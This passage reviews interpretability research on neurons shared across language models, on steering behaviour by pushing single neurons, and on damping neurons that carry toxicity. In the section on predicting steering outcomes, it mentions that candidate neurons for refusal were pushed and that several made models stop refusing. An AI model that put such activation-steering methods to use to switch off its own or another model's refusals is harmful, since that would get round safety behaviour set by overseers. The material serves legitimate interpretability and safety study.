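Dravid and colleagues searched, without using labels, for neurons that have a counterpart in another, independently trained model. They called these Rosetta Neurons. If a neuron represents one important feature, another model trained on similar text will probably also have a neuron for it. A neuron that mixes dozens of minor features is much less likely to have a counterpart, because each model will mix them differently.

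To match two models, they ran the same text, about 10 million tokens, through both. Models can split text into tokens differently, so they averaged each neuron's activations over stretches of text that start and end at token boundaries in both models. They then calculated the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other. Two neurons count as a match only if each one's highest correlation is with the other.

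Dravid and colleagues applied this to base models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, always pairing models of similar size. The models had from about 100 million to about 30 billion parameters, or 40,000 to 2 million neurons. The number of Rosetta Neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons $N$:

$$R = cN^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7$$

With an exponent of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about 10 times as many Rosetta Neurons, so their share of all neurons falls to about a fifth of what it was. With an exponent of 0.5, the share falls to about a seventh, and with 0.7, to just under a third.

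Larger models are often trained on more data, so Dravid and colleagues ran a separate test with small Pythia models that had all been trained on 300 billion tokens. For each size, they matched two training runs that started from different random weights.

| Model | Neurons | Matches after training | Share of neurons | Matches before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% | 51 |
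| Pythia-31M | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% | 101 |
| Pythia-70M | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% | 143 |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% | 97 |
| Pythia-410M | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% | 106 |

The exponent here is 0.68. If the trend continued to 2 million neurons, about 40,000 of them (2%) would be matches, which is more than all the neurons in Pythia-160M. A randomly chosen neuron in a larger model is therefore less likely to be a clean control, but the model as a whole should have many more clean controls.

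Two null tests suggest that the growth in matches doesn't arise merely because larger models offer more candidates for each match. In the first, untrained networks gave few matches and no steady trend, as the last column shows. In the second, Dravid and colleagues shuffled the text positions in one of two trained models, so that each correlation compared activations on different pieces of text. This left only 20 to 100 matches, again with no trend.

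The matching rule may still undercount, because it counts only the best pair if a larger model has several near-duplicate neurons for the same feature. Dravid and colleagues partly addressed this by also accepting pairs in which each neuron was among the other's top few matches. This added pairs, but the exponent stayed well below 1.

### Why the number might grow slowly

Dravid and colleagues explain the trend with a model in which features compete for clean neurons. They rank features by importance and assume that the feature at rank $r$ has importance $w_r \propto r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$. Each feature has an isolation score $s_r$, which is the variance it contributes to the neuron that best represents it, divided by the variance from everything else in that neuron. A score of 9 means that 90% of the neuron's variance comes from the feature.

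The network chooses the isolation scores to solve

$$\max \sum_r w_r \log(1 + s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

The logarithm gives diminishing returns, because cleaning up a mixed neuron helps more than further cleaning a clean one. The limit $\kappa N$ reflects the total variance that $N$ neurons can carry.

At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that receives any. This means that $w_r/(1 + s_r)$ is the same for all of them, which gives

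$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0$$

and zero for every feature beyond the cutoff rank $r_0$. The scores add up to an amount roughly proportional to $r_0^{\beta}$. Since the budget is proportional to $N$, the cutoff rank grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. A feature is clean enough to match across models if its score is above some fixed threshold, and the number of such features also grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to values of $\beta$ between 2 and about 1.4.

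For example, let $\beta = 2$ and the cutoff rank be 100. With four times as many neurons, the cutoff moves to about 200:

| Rank of feature | Isolation, cutoff 100 | Isolation, cutoff 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 399 |
| 50 | 3 | 15 |
| 90 | 0.2 | 3.9 |
| 150 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 |

All the features that were already isolated become cleaner, and some new ones become isolated too. If the threshold is 3, the number of matchable features doubles from 50 to 100 while the number of neurons quadruples. The model assumes that features always outnumber neurons, so the features beyond the cutoff stay mixed together in the other neurons. Dravid and colleagues call this separation between isolated and mixed features the Neuron Polarization Effect.

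Dravid and colleagues reach a different conclusion from Scherlis and colleagues, whose formula gives the same proportion of shared features at every width when importance follows a power law. The results differ because Scherlis and colleagues allow a feature at most one full dimension, so any further dimensions must go to other features. Dravid and colleagues' model has no such limit, so the top features keep absorbing the budget as it grows. With $\beta = 2$, the most important feature takes about 60% of the budget at any size. A real network seems unlikely to devote that much to a neuron that is already 99.99% clean.

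Dravid and colleagues did not measure $\beta$ separately either. Their simulations reproduced the predicted exponents, but started from the isolation scores that the theory predicts. They therefore show that the matching procedure can recover such scores, but not that real networks have them. The theory plausibly explains the trend, but the evidence for the trend comes from the counts.

### Whether the shared neurons are cleaner

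The theory predicts that Rosetta Neurons become more selective as models grow, while other neurons stay mixed. To test this, Dravid and colleagues compared each neuron's write direction with the direction of every token in the output head. They then calculated the excess kurtosis of each neuron's similarities, which is zero for a bell curve and high when a few values stand out. A neuron that strongly promotes a handful of tokens therefore has a high kurtosis.

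In the Pythia models, the average kurtosis of Rosetta Neurons rose with model size, while that of the other neurons stayed near zero. OPT and Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern. The pattern also held in Pythia for the kurtosis of each neuron's value before the nonlinearity, which measures what activates the neuron rather than what it writes.

The features also became more specialised. In larger Pythia models, a larger share of the Rosetta Neurons' strongest activations were on code and mathematics, while other neurons showed no such shift. This is what one would expect if increasingly rare features were crossing the threshold. It is encouraging for anyone who wants to control a rare behaviour, but Dravid and colleagues did not look for neurons specific to toxic language or refusal.

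Their most striking example is a neuron in layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B that responds to JavaScript. They used its average activation to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages, where JavaScript makes up about 6% of the text. The neuron's F1 was 0.98, the same as when they prompted the whole model to name the language. Another neuron in the same layer also seemed to respond to JavaScript, but it had no match in the other model and responded to PHP and other web code too. Its F1 was 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of random selection.

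This is one pair of neurons, and Dravid and colleagues selected each as the strongest candidate of its kind, so a typical Rosetta Neuron may be less impressive. The experiment also used the neuron only as a detector and did not test whether increasing its activation makes the model write JavaScript.

Dravid and colleagues found some causal evidence that Pythia-160M depends on its Rosetta Neurons. When they zeroed 2,672 Rosetta Neurons, about 7% of the model's neurons, perplexity rose much more than when they zeroed the same number of other neurons from the same layers. But they tested only this one small model, and only by zeroing, which can exaggerate a neuron's role.

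Dravid and colleagues found similar growth in most of the image models they tested, but not in DINOv3, whose training adds constraints on its internal representations. They suspect these constraints change how the neurons organise features. They tested only base language models, so whether training a model to follow instructions has a similar effect remains open.

### Do the two trends conflict?

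Wang and colleagues' score can fall even as Rosetta Neurons grow more selective, because it comes from a random sample of neurons. Rosetta Neurons are a minority of such a sample, and their share shrinks as models grow. Going by the counts from the two Pythia runs, a sample of 1,000 neurons would include about 125 Rosetta Neurons at 70 million parameters and, if the trend continues, about 31 at 6.9 billion.

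The average can therefore fall while the best neurons improve. Suppose Rosetta Neurons average 5 on Wang and colleagues' score in the small model and 8 in the large one, while all other neurons average 1.5 in both. These scores are invented, but with the shares of Rosetta Neurons given above, the overall average still falls from 1.9 to 1.7. Sparse probing selects the best neurons for each feature, so the average improvement Gurnee and colleagues saw is unsurprising.

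This makes the findings compatible, but it doesn't prove that the changing mix of neurons lowered the score. Calculating Wang and colleagues' score separately for matched and unmatched neurons in the same Pythia models would test this directly. If the score rose for the matched neurons, the disagreement would largely disappear. If it fell for them too, either the score or the kurtosis would be measuring something other than selectivity.

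### What the measures can get wrong

These measures are all indirect evidence about features. Kurtosis over the vocabulary is high for a neuron that promotes a few tokens, but it can also be low for a neuron that represents a single feature. Such a neuron could slightly promote thousands of French words, or produce output that only later layers use. A kurtosis near zero is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents several features.

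For image models, Dravid and colleagues instead asked GPT-5.4 whether the 20 images that most activated a neuron shared one visual feature. The proportion of neurons judged to do so rose with model size for Rosetta Neurons and fell for the others. In a separate check, GPT-5.4 predicted which new images would activate a neuron with 79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Its judgements are therefore informative, but they depend on what counts as one feature. As Dravid and colleagues point out, a neuron that responds to cats and dogs is monosemantic if "mammal" counts as the feature and polysemantic if each species counts as its own.

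Some measures also confuse shared spelling with shared meaning. A neuron that responds to "bank" in sentences about both money and rivers seems to mix two unrelated features, but it may simply detect the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested this in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They took 407 words with at least two distinct meanings and compared MLP activations between pairs of sentences:

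| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (money) twice | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
| **Different word** | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

In all nine models, activations overlapped more between sentences that used the same word with different meanings than between sentences that used synonyms. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for synonyms. To compare models, Ait Hou and Hwa divided this difference by the difference in similarity between the same word with the same meaning and unrelated words. The ratio was 0.45 in LLaMA-2-70B. In GPT-2 (117 million parameters), it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so its later layers depend less on spelling. The lowest ratio in any layer was also 0.29 in Pythia-12B and 0.25 in LLaMA-2-13B, which suggests that this dependence does not go away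 in larger models.

In text containing words with several meanings, about 57% of the input pairs that led a standard measure to flag a neuron as polysemantic shared a word. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the measure in GPT-2, they reclassified only 6.5% to 10.4% of the flagged neurons, though they consider this a conservative estimate. Shared spelling is unlikely to explain the fall that Wang and colleagues found, since their labels apply to whole texts rather than single words.

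Words with more than one meaning could affect the results for Rosetta Neurons, however. Two models may both have a neuron for the word "bank", and this neuron could match across models and have a high kurtosis while responding to both meanings. This would seriously limit its use for control. A neuron that responds to the word "shoot" might seem to control only threats, but turning it down would also affect sentences about photography.

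Ait Hou and Hwa's ablations show the same problem on a small scale. In GPT-2, they replaced neurons' activations with their averages and measured how far the damage was confined to one meaning of a word. The damage was 6.6 times as specific for neurons that distinguished the meanings as for neurons that responded to both. But in every layer, under 1% of GPT-2's neurons made the distinction strongly.

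In models of up to 345 million parameters, ablating the neurons that distinguish meanings changed the model's predictions 3 to 5 times as much as ablating other neurons, but in models of 12 to 13 billion parameters the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1. About 50 neurons were ablated whether the layer had 3,000 or 20,000, so the weaker effect may reflect the smaller share removed rather than a change in what the neurons do.

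## What happens when a single neuron is pushed

Ablating neurons and pushing a single neuron can give different results. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) ablated up to 200 neurons that they had linked to the choice between English and Chinese in Qwen3-4B, and the model never switched to Chinese. But when Liu pushed a single neuron in the same model, its answers switched to Chinese. Liu also proposed a rule for how large a push has to be and how large is too large.

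### The dose as a rotation

A dose $t$ adds $t\mathbf{v}$ to the residual stream $\mathbf{r}$, where $\mathbf{v}$ is the neuron's write direction. Every later layer rescales the stream to a standard size before using it, so a dose's effect depends on how far it turns the stream towards $\mathbf{v}$.

To measure this, Liu compares the dose with a budget $B$:

$$B = \frac{|\mathbf{r}|}{|\mathbf{v}|}, \qquad g = \frac{t}{B}$$

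The ratio $g$ is the length of what the neuron adds, divided by the length of the stream it adds it to. For most neurons, $\mathbf{v}$ starts out almost at right angles to $\mathbf{r}$, so the two vectors form the short sides of a right triangle. The alignment between the new stream and $\mathbf{v}$, which is the cosine of the angle between them, is then

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}$$

For example, if the stream has length 100 and the write direction has length 2, then $B$ is 50. A dose of 16 gives an alignment of about 0.3, a dose of 50 gives 0.71, and a dose of 500 gives 0.995, which leaves almost nothing of the stream's original direction. Measurements in six models matched the formula to two decimal places. The formula is mostly trigonometry, so the match confirms that the write direction is perpendicular to the stream but does not show how behaviour changes.

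Liu claims that this scale has two thresholds for behaviour: a trigger, where the behaviour changes, and a ceiling, where the text collapses into repetition or scrambled words. A neuron can control the behaviour only if the trigger comes before the ceiling, which Liu calls the control-window law. Liu admits that this is close to a definition, because "control" here just means that the behaviour has changed and the text is still coherent. The law is informative only if one can predict both thresholds before trying the doses.

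### Turning addition into multiplication

The clearest example is the neuron that makes Llama-3.1-8B multiply instead of add. Given "3 + 4 =" and a large enough dose, the model writes "3 × 4 = 12" rather than 7. The dose changes the operation, but the model still calculates correctly, so its answer can be scored by exact match with the product.

The switch happens at an alignment of about 0.3. Solving the formula for $g$ gives the dose:

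$$g = \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{1-0.3^2}} \approx 0.31$$

The neuron has to add a vector about 31% as long as the stream, which turns the stream by about 17 degrees. Random neurons in the same model make the text collapse at an average $g$ of 1.46, which puts the ceiling at $1.46/\sqrt{1+1.46^2}$, or about 0.83. The largest usable dose is therefore more than four times the smallest.

Liu gave the same treatment to ten random neurons in the same layer, matched for $B$. None made the model multiply, and it kept giving correct sums. The multiplication neuron still made the model multiply when the prompt contained worked examples of addition. The Chinese neuron in Qwen3-4B passed similar tests, switching the output language even when the prompt told the model to answer only in English.

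The two neurons act at different speeds. In the arithmetic test, the product never appeared within the first six generated tokens at any of 13 doses. It appeared at the eighth, and larger doses did not make it appear sooner. The language switch usually happened at the first token, but it took much longer close to the trigger, with 96 tokens needed at an alignment of 0.20 compared with one at 0.28. The trigger therefore depends partly on how many tokens one reads, and a test that checked only the next token would miss the multiplication neuron's effect.

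When the dose stopped, the model mostly went back to addition but usually kept writing in Chinese. The Chinese text it had already written seems to explain why it didn't switch back. When Liu supplied a Chinese opening and no dose, the model continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts.

### Where the text collapses

To find the ceiling, Liu pushed random neurons in eight models increasingly hard until the text became repetitive, as shown by a drop in the share of distinct word pairs. The participation ratio in the table is roughly the number of dimensions over which the residual stream's length is spread.

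| Model | $g$ at collapse | Ceiling | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.43 | 0.82 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.62 | 0.85 | 7.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.38 | 0.81 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.37 | 0.81 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.65 | 0.86 | 18.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 1.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.79 | 0.87 | 184 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.46 | 0.83 | 25.3 |

Seven of the eight models collapse at similar relative doses, but Gemma-3-4B collapses at about a fifth of the usual level. Its ceiling of 0.30 is no higher than the trigger for arithmetic or language switching in the other models, and well below the typical trigger for refusal, so there is no window between trigger and collapse. Liu attributes this to nearly all the length of Gemma's stream lying in one dimension, so that a dose that is small relative to the whole stream can still overwhelm the part that carries most of the information.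 This is plausible, but it rests on one model. Across all eight, the correlation between the participation ratio and $g$ at collapse is not statistically significant.

Independent work on steering with whole directions, rather than single neurons, supports the idea that too large a dose overrides the prompt. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved that as the dose grows, a transformer's next-token scores approach values that depend only on the steering direction. They also showed, in a simplified model, that prediction error rises with the square of a small dose, so even a small dose does some damage. Both patterns appeared in their experiments on eleven models of up to several billion parameters.

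A push below the ceiling is therefore not necessarily safe. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that as steering grew stronger, coherence fell steadily, while the desired trait rose and then fell. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), the largest push that preserved task performance in all the models was 20% of the stream's length, less than the 31% that the multiplication neuron needs. The comparison is loose because a direction chosen to carry a concept may disturb a model more than one neuron's write of the same length. Even so, a test for repetitive text could easily miss a decline in task performance.

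### Why some neurons have no window

A window may not exist if the ceiling is low, as it is in Gemma. Another obstacle in Gemma-3 is the extra normalisation, which caps how much one neuron can add to the stream. The alignment never passed 0.19 however far Liu raised the activations of four Gemma neurons, and the text stayed coherent. Adding the write direction directly to the stream avoids this cap, but the text then becomes incoherent before the behaviour changes.

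A neuron can also be too late in the network to affect behaviour. Pushing either of two neurons in the last layers of Qwen models did not change the behaviour at any dose that kept the output coherent. Liu attributes this to too few layers remaining to respond to the change. If the absolute number of remaining layers matters, neurons in the final tenth of an 80-layer model would be more likely to affect behaviour than those in the final tenth of a 36-layer model, but nobody has tested this.

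Some behaviours may have no single controlling neuron. Liu looked for one that would make Llama-3.1-8B answer in JSON, a structured data format, rather than in prose. Liu scored all 57,344 neurons in four layers by how strongly they promoted an opening bracket, then tested the top 24 in each layer. Many produced the bracket, but the best gave valid JSON on only one prompt in four. A separate scan of 1,200 neurons found none that reversed the direction of a sorting task. Arithmetic and language switching may therefore be unusually easy cases.

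### How well the predictions held

The main test of the law used 15 new candidate neurons for controlling refusal, from five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Before pushing each neuron, Liu recorded a prediction based on the model's weights, one run on ordinary text and the type of behaviour. The predicted ceilings were off by 0.14 on average, and by about 0.07 for neurons in the first 80% of the layers. The predictions of whether a window existed were right for 11 of the 15 neurons, while always guessing "yes" would have been right for ten.

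Even that small advantage came from Gemma, since both correct "no window" verdicts were for Gemma neurons. Among the other 13 neurons, Liu's verdicts were right for nine, while always guessing "yes" would have been right for ten. By Liu's figures for each neuron, guessing a ceiling of 0.83 for every neuron outside Gemma and 0.30 for the two inside it gives the same average error of 0.14. The adjustments for individual neurons therefore did not improve accuracy in this test.

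The budget $B$ is more useful than these results suggest, because it puts all the neurons on one scale. The stream's length varies about tenfold between layers, so a raw dose that does nothing in one layer can wreck the text in another. Most models collapse at a dose of around 1.5 in units of $B$. Liu found one neuron that seemed only destructive at a conventional fixed dose but had a clear window when the dose was set in units of $B$.

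The trigger is much harder to predict. Liu estimated it mainly from the type of behaviour, and the measured values ranged from about half to one and a half times the estimate. An attempt to predict it from the effects of small, harmless doses failed. In Qwen2.5-3B, controlling neurons scored 0.16 on average, compared with 0.13 for random neurons in the same layers. For now, the only way to learn whether a neuron can change the behaviour is to push it hard enough to do so.

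No neuron met the condition Liu set in advance for rejecting the law, but the condition is lenient, because a neuron that never changes the behaviour at any dose that keeps the text coherent is counted as having no reachable trigger rather than as a failed prediction. For refusal, counting non-refusals also overstates the harm, because several neurons made a model stop refusing but produce fluent text that contained nothing a person could act on.

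### Finding the neuron

Contrastive ranking is one of the two main ways researchers choose which neurons to dose. They run the model on pairs of prompts that differ in the behaviour, such as the same question in English and in Chinese, and rank neurons by how much their activations differ. Liu, Li and Wu multiply this difference by how directly the neuron's write direction favours one answer over the other. Two runs per prompt are enough to score every neuron. In the later work, Liu mostly ranks by the activation difference alone and then tests the candidates with doses.

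The alternative is to rank neurons by gradient. Let $M$ be the model's score for the desired answer minus its score for the usual answer. A neuron's gradient is the slope of $M$ with respect to that neuron's activation, measured at the activation's normal value. A single backward pass computes the gradients for all neurons.

A large gradient need not mean control, because a slope at the starting point describes only very small doses. For an alignment $c$, one can approximate the change by

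$$M(c) \approx M_0 + \alpha c + \tfrac12 \beta c^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the slope and $\beta$ the curvature. Suppose that $M_0 = -1$ and the behaviour changes when $M$ reaches zero. A neuron with $\alpha = 2$ and no curvature gets there at an alignment of 0.5. One with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 30$ gets there at 0.26, although its gradient is zero. These numbers are invented, but the multiplication neuron behaves somewhat like the latter. Among 61 neurons, it had the lowest gradient and the highest curvature. Liu's interpretation is that such neurons barely affect the answer directly, and that later layers amplify the small change they make. Ranking by curvature is no solution, however. In two Qwen models, the neurons with the highest curvature had no effect on arithmetic.

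A longer write direction also increases a neuron's gradient without giving more control. Suppose two neurons in the same layer have write directions that point the same way, but one is twice as long. The longer one has twice the gradient but half the budget, so the text collapses at half the dose. It offers no more control because it turns the stream in the same way.

Liu compared gradient ranking with a filter designed to remove neurons prone to collapse, testing both on refusal in Qwen2.5-3B. The top 20 neurons by gradient included none of four known controllers, while the 19 that passed the filter included all four. This comparison probably favours the filter, since Liu generally found controllers by contrastive ranking. A fairer measure is how often the selected neurons changed the behaviour coherently, which was in 54 of 456 trials for the filter and 18 of 480 for gradient ranking.

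Liu limits the claim to local gradients of the next token, and other results show why that matters. Liu, Li and Wu also tried integrated gradients, which average the slope over a range of activations. They ablated the top 50 neurons from each ranking and measured how much this weakened the model's preference for refusing. In Qwen3-4B, contrastive ranking did better, with a drop of 61% against 52% for the best gradient method. In Llama-3.1-8B, integrated gradients did better, at 43% against 30%. (These are ablations of groups, so they don't show which ranking is better at finding a single neuron to push.)

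Gradients can find single controllers too. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, used them to narrow down the neurons that might affect whether a model recommends buying or selling a stock. They then dosed the candidates and kept the one that best reproduced target leanings on stocks they had not used for calibration. They found a working neuron in all five of their models. Arora and colleagues, who rank neurons by attribution, found one that switches the answer from a state's capital to the state itself in most of their examples. Gradients may work better for such choices because they depend on a single answer, whereas the switch to multiplication takes about eight tokens to develop. It can therefore be reasonable to start with neurons that have high gradients, as long as those with low gradients are not ruled out.

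### What might change in larger models

Liu studied models with 2 to 8 billion parameters but did not fit the budget, the trigger or the ceiling against size. The relative dose at collapse is almost the same in Qwen3.5-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, but this comparison is not enough to establish a trend because it covers only two models, from different families.

The budget probably depends on the model family as much as on size. According to *Intrinsic Structure* (2026), the stream's length grows by a factor of 4.3 across the layers of GPT-2 small (about 120 million parameters), 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. A larger budget can be matched with a larger dose, but it makes comparisons at a fixed dose misleading. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) shows this for whole directions that switch English to Chinese. The same nominal dose changed the stream by very different proportions in Qwen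 3.5-2B and Granite-4.1-8B. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) describes a similar problem within one 2-billion-parameter model, where the same list of doses pushed about 2.5 times as hard at layer 24 as at layer 22, and the text became incoherent. A study that used one fixed dose could therefore conclude that a larger model resists control when the dose was just too small or too large for it.

The window would close in larger models if the trigger rose or the ceiling fell in relative terms. For example, a model might need a harder push if more of its other parts support the original behaviour. The trigger also seems to depend on training. Liu compared base and instruct versions of the same models and found that the neurons that control refusal had mostly kept their write directions, but pushing them changed the decision only in the instruct versions.

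Liu, Li and Wu compared the last MLP's contribution to a behaviour with what the residual stream already carries in five Qwen models. Liu describes the single-neuron ratio $g$ as a version of this measure. The values were 0.34 at 2 billion parameters, 0.57 and 0.32 in two models with 4 billion, 1.06 at 7 billion and 0.23 at 14 billion, with no steady trend. The models come from three generations with different training, and Liu, Li and Wu think these differences matter more than size.

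The best evidence that one neuron can still control something in a larger model comes from Park and colleagues. They tested five models, four ranging from Qwen3-8B to Mistral-Small-24B, and Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token. In every model, pushing a single neuron harder steadily shifted the balance of recommendations from buying to selling, or the reverse. In four of the five, including Mistral, the balance ranged from nearly all buying to nearly all selling. Scores on seven benchmarks changed by at most 1.6 percentage points at three moderate settings.

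However, this behaviour was easy to control. The prompts gave equal evidence for buying and selling and allowed no other answer, so even a small push could tip the decision. Replacing addition with multiplication, by contrast, means overriding an answer that the prompt clearly calls for. The dose needed to make Qwen3-8B neutral also depended on the task. It was −11.44 in the original test and −34.42 when the model had to search for its own evidence.

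In Gemma-4-12B, one of the five models, the neuron worked over nearly the full range, unlike in Liu's results for Gemma-3-4B. Gemma 4 may have a higher ceiling, or the trigger for a balanced choice may be so low that even a capped neuron can reach it. Park and colleagues did not measure $B$ or the trigger, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) separates rotation from changes in length in models of up to 70 billion parameters, but it steers whole directions rather than neurons.

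Park and colleagues report their doses in each neuron's own activation units. Dividing each dose by the model's $B$, which requires only the model's weights and one run on ordinary text, would show whether the 24-billion-parameter model needed a larger relative push than the 8-billion-parameter one. To separate the effect of size from that of model family, someone would then have to repeat the test on several sizes of the same model, ideally with a behaviour that the prompt does not leave evenly balanced.

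## Reducing toxic language and other faults by adjusting sets of neurons

Attempts to reduce faults such as toxic language usually adjust many neurons at once. The standard example is AURA, from *Whispering Experts*, a 2024 paper by Suau, Delobelle and colleagues at Apple. They tested it on models with 1.5 to 40 billion parameters, including two sizes each of the Falcon and MPT families. Newer models have replaced all of these, but later studies still use AURA as a baseline.

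### Scoring each neuron

In 2022, Suau and two colleagues showed that they could make a model write about a concept by holding certain "expert" neurons at the values they normally take when the concept is present. Setting the same neurons to zero did not remove the concept from the text. A second attempt at removal led to AURA.

An expert for toxicity is a neuron whose activation separates toxic sentences from non-toxic ones. To find these neurons, Suau and colleagues ran 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic Wikipedia comments through each model and recorded each neuron's highest value on each comment. They then calculated its AUROC, the probability that a random toxic comment produces a higher value than a random non-toxic one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. AURA multiplies every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 by

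$$\alpha_j = 1 - 2(\text{AUROC}_j - 0.5)$$

An AUROC of 0.5 gives a factor of 1, which leaves the neuron unchanged. An AUROC of 0.75 gives 0.5, which halves its output, and an AUROC of 1 gives 0, which mutes it. No neuron was a perfect detector, and the smallest factor in each model was between about 0.2 and 0.3, corresponding to an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.9. The factors don't depend on the text, so a developer can multiply them into the weights once and the model runs at its normal speed.

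Suau and colleagues measured values before the nonlinearity, and their counts include the outputs of the down-projection. In gated models they scored the gate and the value it multiplies separately, so multiplying both by 0.5 cuts the neuron's activation to roughly a quarter. By this count, AURA damped between 23% and 31% of the units in each model, but many of the changes must have been tiny. With 2,500 comments, a neuron unrelated to toxicity would typically score about 0.014 above or below 0.5 by chance, and a score that far above 0.5 gives a factor of 0.97.

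### Why zeroing fails and damping does not

Suau and colleagues compared several interventions on MPT-7B, which had a perplexity of 5.98 on Wikipedia text before any change:

| Intervention | Units changed | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | best number of top experts | 1.1 times lower | +0.06 |
| Zeroing | all with AUROC above 0.5 | – | above 1,000 |
| One damping factor for all | best number of top experts | 2.3 times lower | +0.92 |
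| One damping factor for all | all with AUROC above 0.5 | – | above 1,000 |
| AURA | all with AUROC above 0.5 | 1.8 times lower | +0.34 |

Once more than about 2,000 expert units were zeroed, toxicity began to rise along with perplexity. Changing random units raised perplexity but left toxicity almost the same, so the expert units are connected to toxic language.

A simple calculation shows why many small changes can do less damage than a few large ones. Suppose each neuron carries an amount $s$ of the toxic feature and an amount $c$ of unrelated features. Multiplying $k$ neurons by $\alpha$ removes $k(1-\alpha)s$ of the toxic feature. If the unrelated effects point in random directions, their squares add up, and the total disturbance is $k(1-\alpha)^2c^2$. Three ways of removing the same amount of the toxic feature then have very different costs:

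| Neurons changed | Factor | Toxic feature removed | Squared disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000$s$ | 1,000$c^2$ |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 1,000$s$ | 500$c^2$ |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 1,000$s$ | 100$c^2$ |

This works only as long as the extra neurons carry as much of the toxic feature as the first ones. In a real model, lower-ranked neurons carry less of it, so applying the same factor to more neurons eventually adds disturbance with little benefit. That would explain why using one factor for all neurons also ruined MPT-7B. AURA avoids this by changing weaker experts less.

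In the study's two gated models, however, zeroing reduced toxicity more than AURA did. In Mistral-7B, zeroing cut toxicity by a factor of 3.7, compared with 2.2 for AURA, and raised perplexity slightly less. In Llama-2-7B, the factors were 2.9 for zeroing and 1.7 for AURA, and perplexity rose by a similar amount with both. But zeroing also lowered Llama-2-7B's average score on five question-answering and common-sense tests by four points, while AURA left it unchanged. Suau and colleagues suspect that the gating affects the result but did not test this.

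### Two pairs of models

The main toxicity score is the chance that a classifier judges at least one of a model's 25 continuations of a prompt to be toxic. TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

| Model | Toxicity score | Reduction | Perplexity | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 → 0.180 | 2.1 times | 9.00 → 9.52 | −15.5 points |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 → 0.243 | 1.6 times | 7.39 → 7.63 | −4.8 points |
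| MPT-7B | 0.333 → 0.187 | 1.8 times | 5.98 → 6.32 | −9.4 points |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 → 0.240 | 1.6 times | 5.72 → 5.98 | −5.6 points |

AURA reduced toxicity at every model size Suau and colleagues tested, but in both families the reduction was smaller in the larger model. Human ratings showed the same pattern. Raters judged AURA's text the less toxic of the two in 44% of comparisons for Falcon-7B and 34% for Falcon-40B, and in 36% for the smaller MPT model and 31% for the larger.

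The side effects were also smaller in the larger models. (The drop in TriviaQA is overstated because AURA made the answers wordier and the test requires an exact match. Allowing for this in Falcon-7B reduced the loss to about 9 points.) AURA may therefore simply have been a weaker intervention in the larger models, since it has no strength setting and its factors depend only on how well the neurons detect toxicity. For each 1% rise in perplexity, the toxicity score fell by 0.035 in Falcon-7B and 0.047 in Falcon-40B, and by 0.026 in the smaller MPT model and 0.033 in the larger. The larger models did better by this measure, although a stronger intervention might not keep the same ratio. In MPT, the total fall in the score was also slightly greater in the larger model, at 0.152 compared with 0.146. It was smaller as a proportion only because MPT-30B was more toxic at the start.

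Two pairs of models are too few to show whether size matters, because even if it made no difference, both pairs would show a weaker effect in the larger model one time in four by chance. The reductions in the four 7-billion-parameter base models ranged from 1.7 to 2.2 times, a spread as wide as the gap between the two Falcons, so something other than size affects the result. GPT2-XL, the smallest model at 1.5 billion parameters, had the smallest reduction, at 1.3 times. Showing a trend would require several sizes from one family, with the intervention strength adjusted until perplexity rose equally in each.

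### Recognising toxic text and writing it

AURA picks neurons by how they respond when the model reads toxic text, but it is meant to change what the model writes. *Redefining Experts* (Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) argues that detecting toxic text and generating it are separate functions, and that damping the detecting neurons can make a model worse at recognising toxicity. AURA's results are consistent with this. Llama-2-7B's perplexity on toxic comments rose from 57 to about 3,850, while its perplexity on Wikipedia rose only from 6 to 8. Suau and colleagues count this as a success because toxic text has become improbable, but it could be a serious loss for a model that has to moderate or discuss abusive comments.

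Shaik and colleagues also argue that single neurons are poor detectors. Across four models, neuron-based classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.547 on English comments, compared with 0.633 for classifiers that used a whole layer. This objection is weaker because AURA's strongest experts score 0.85 or more, and AURA barely changes a neuron that scores 0.547.

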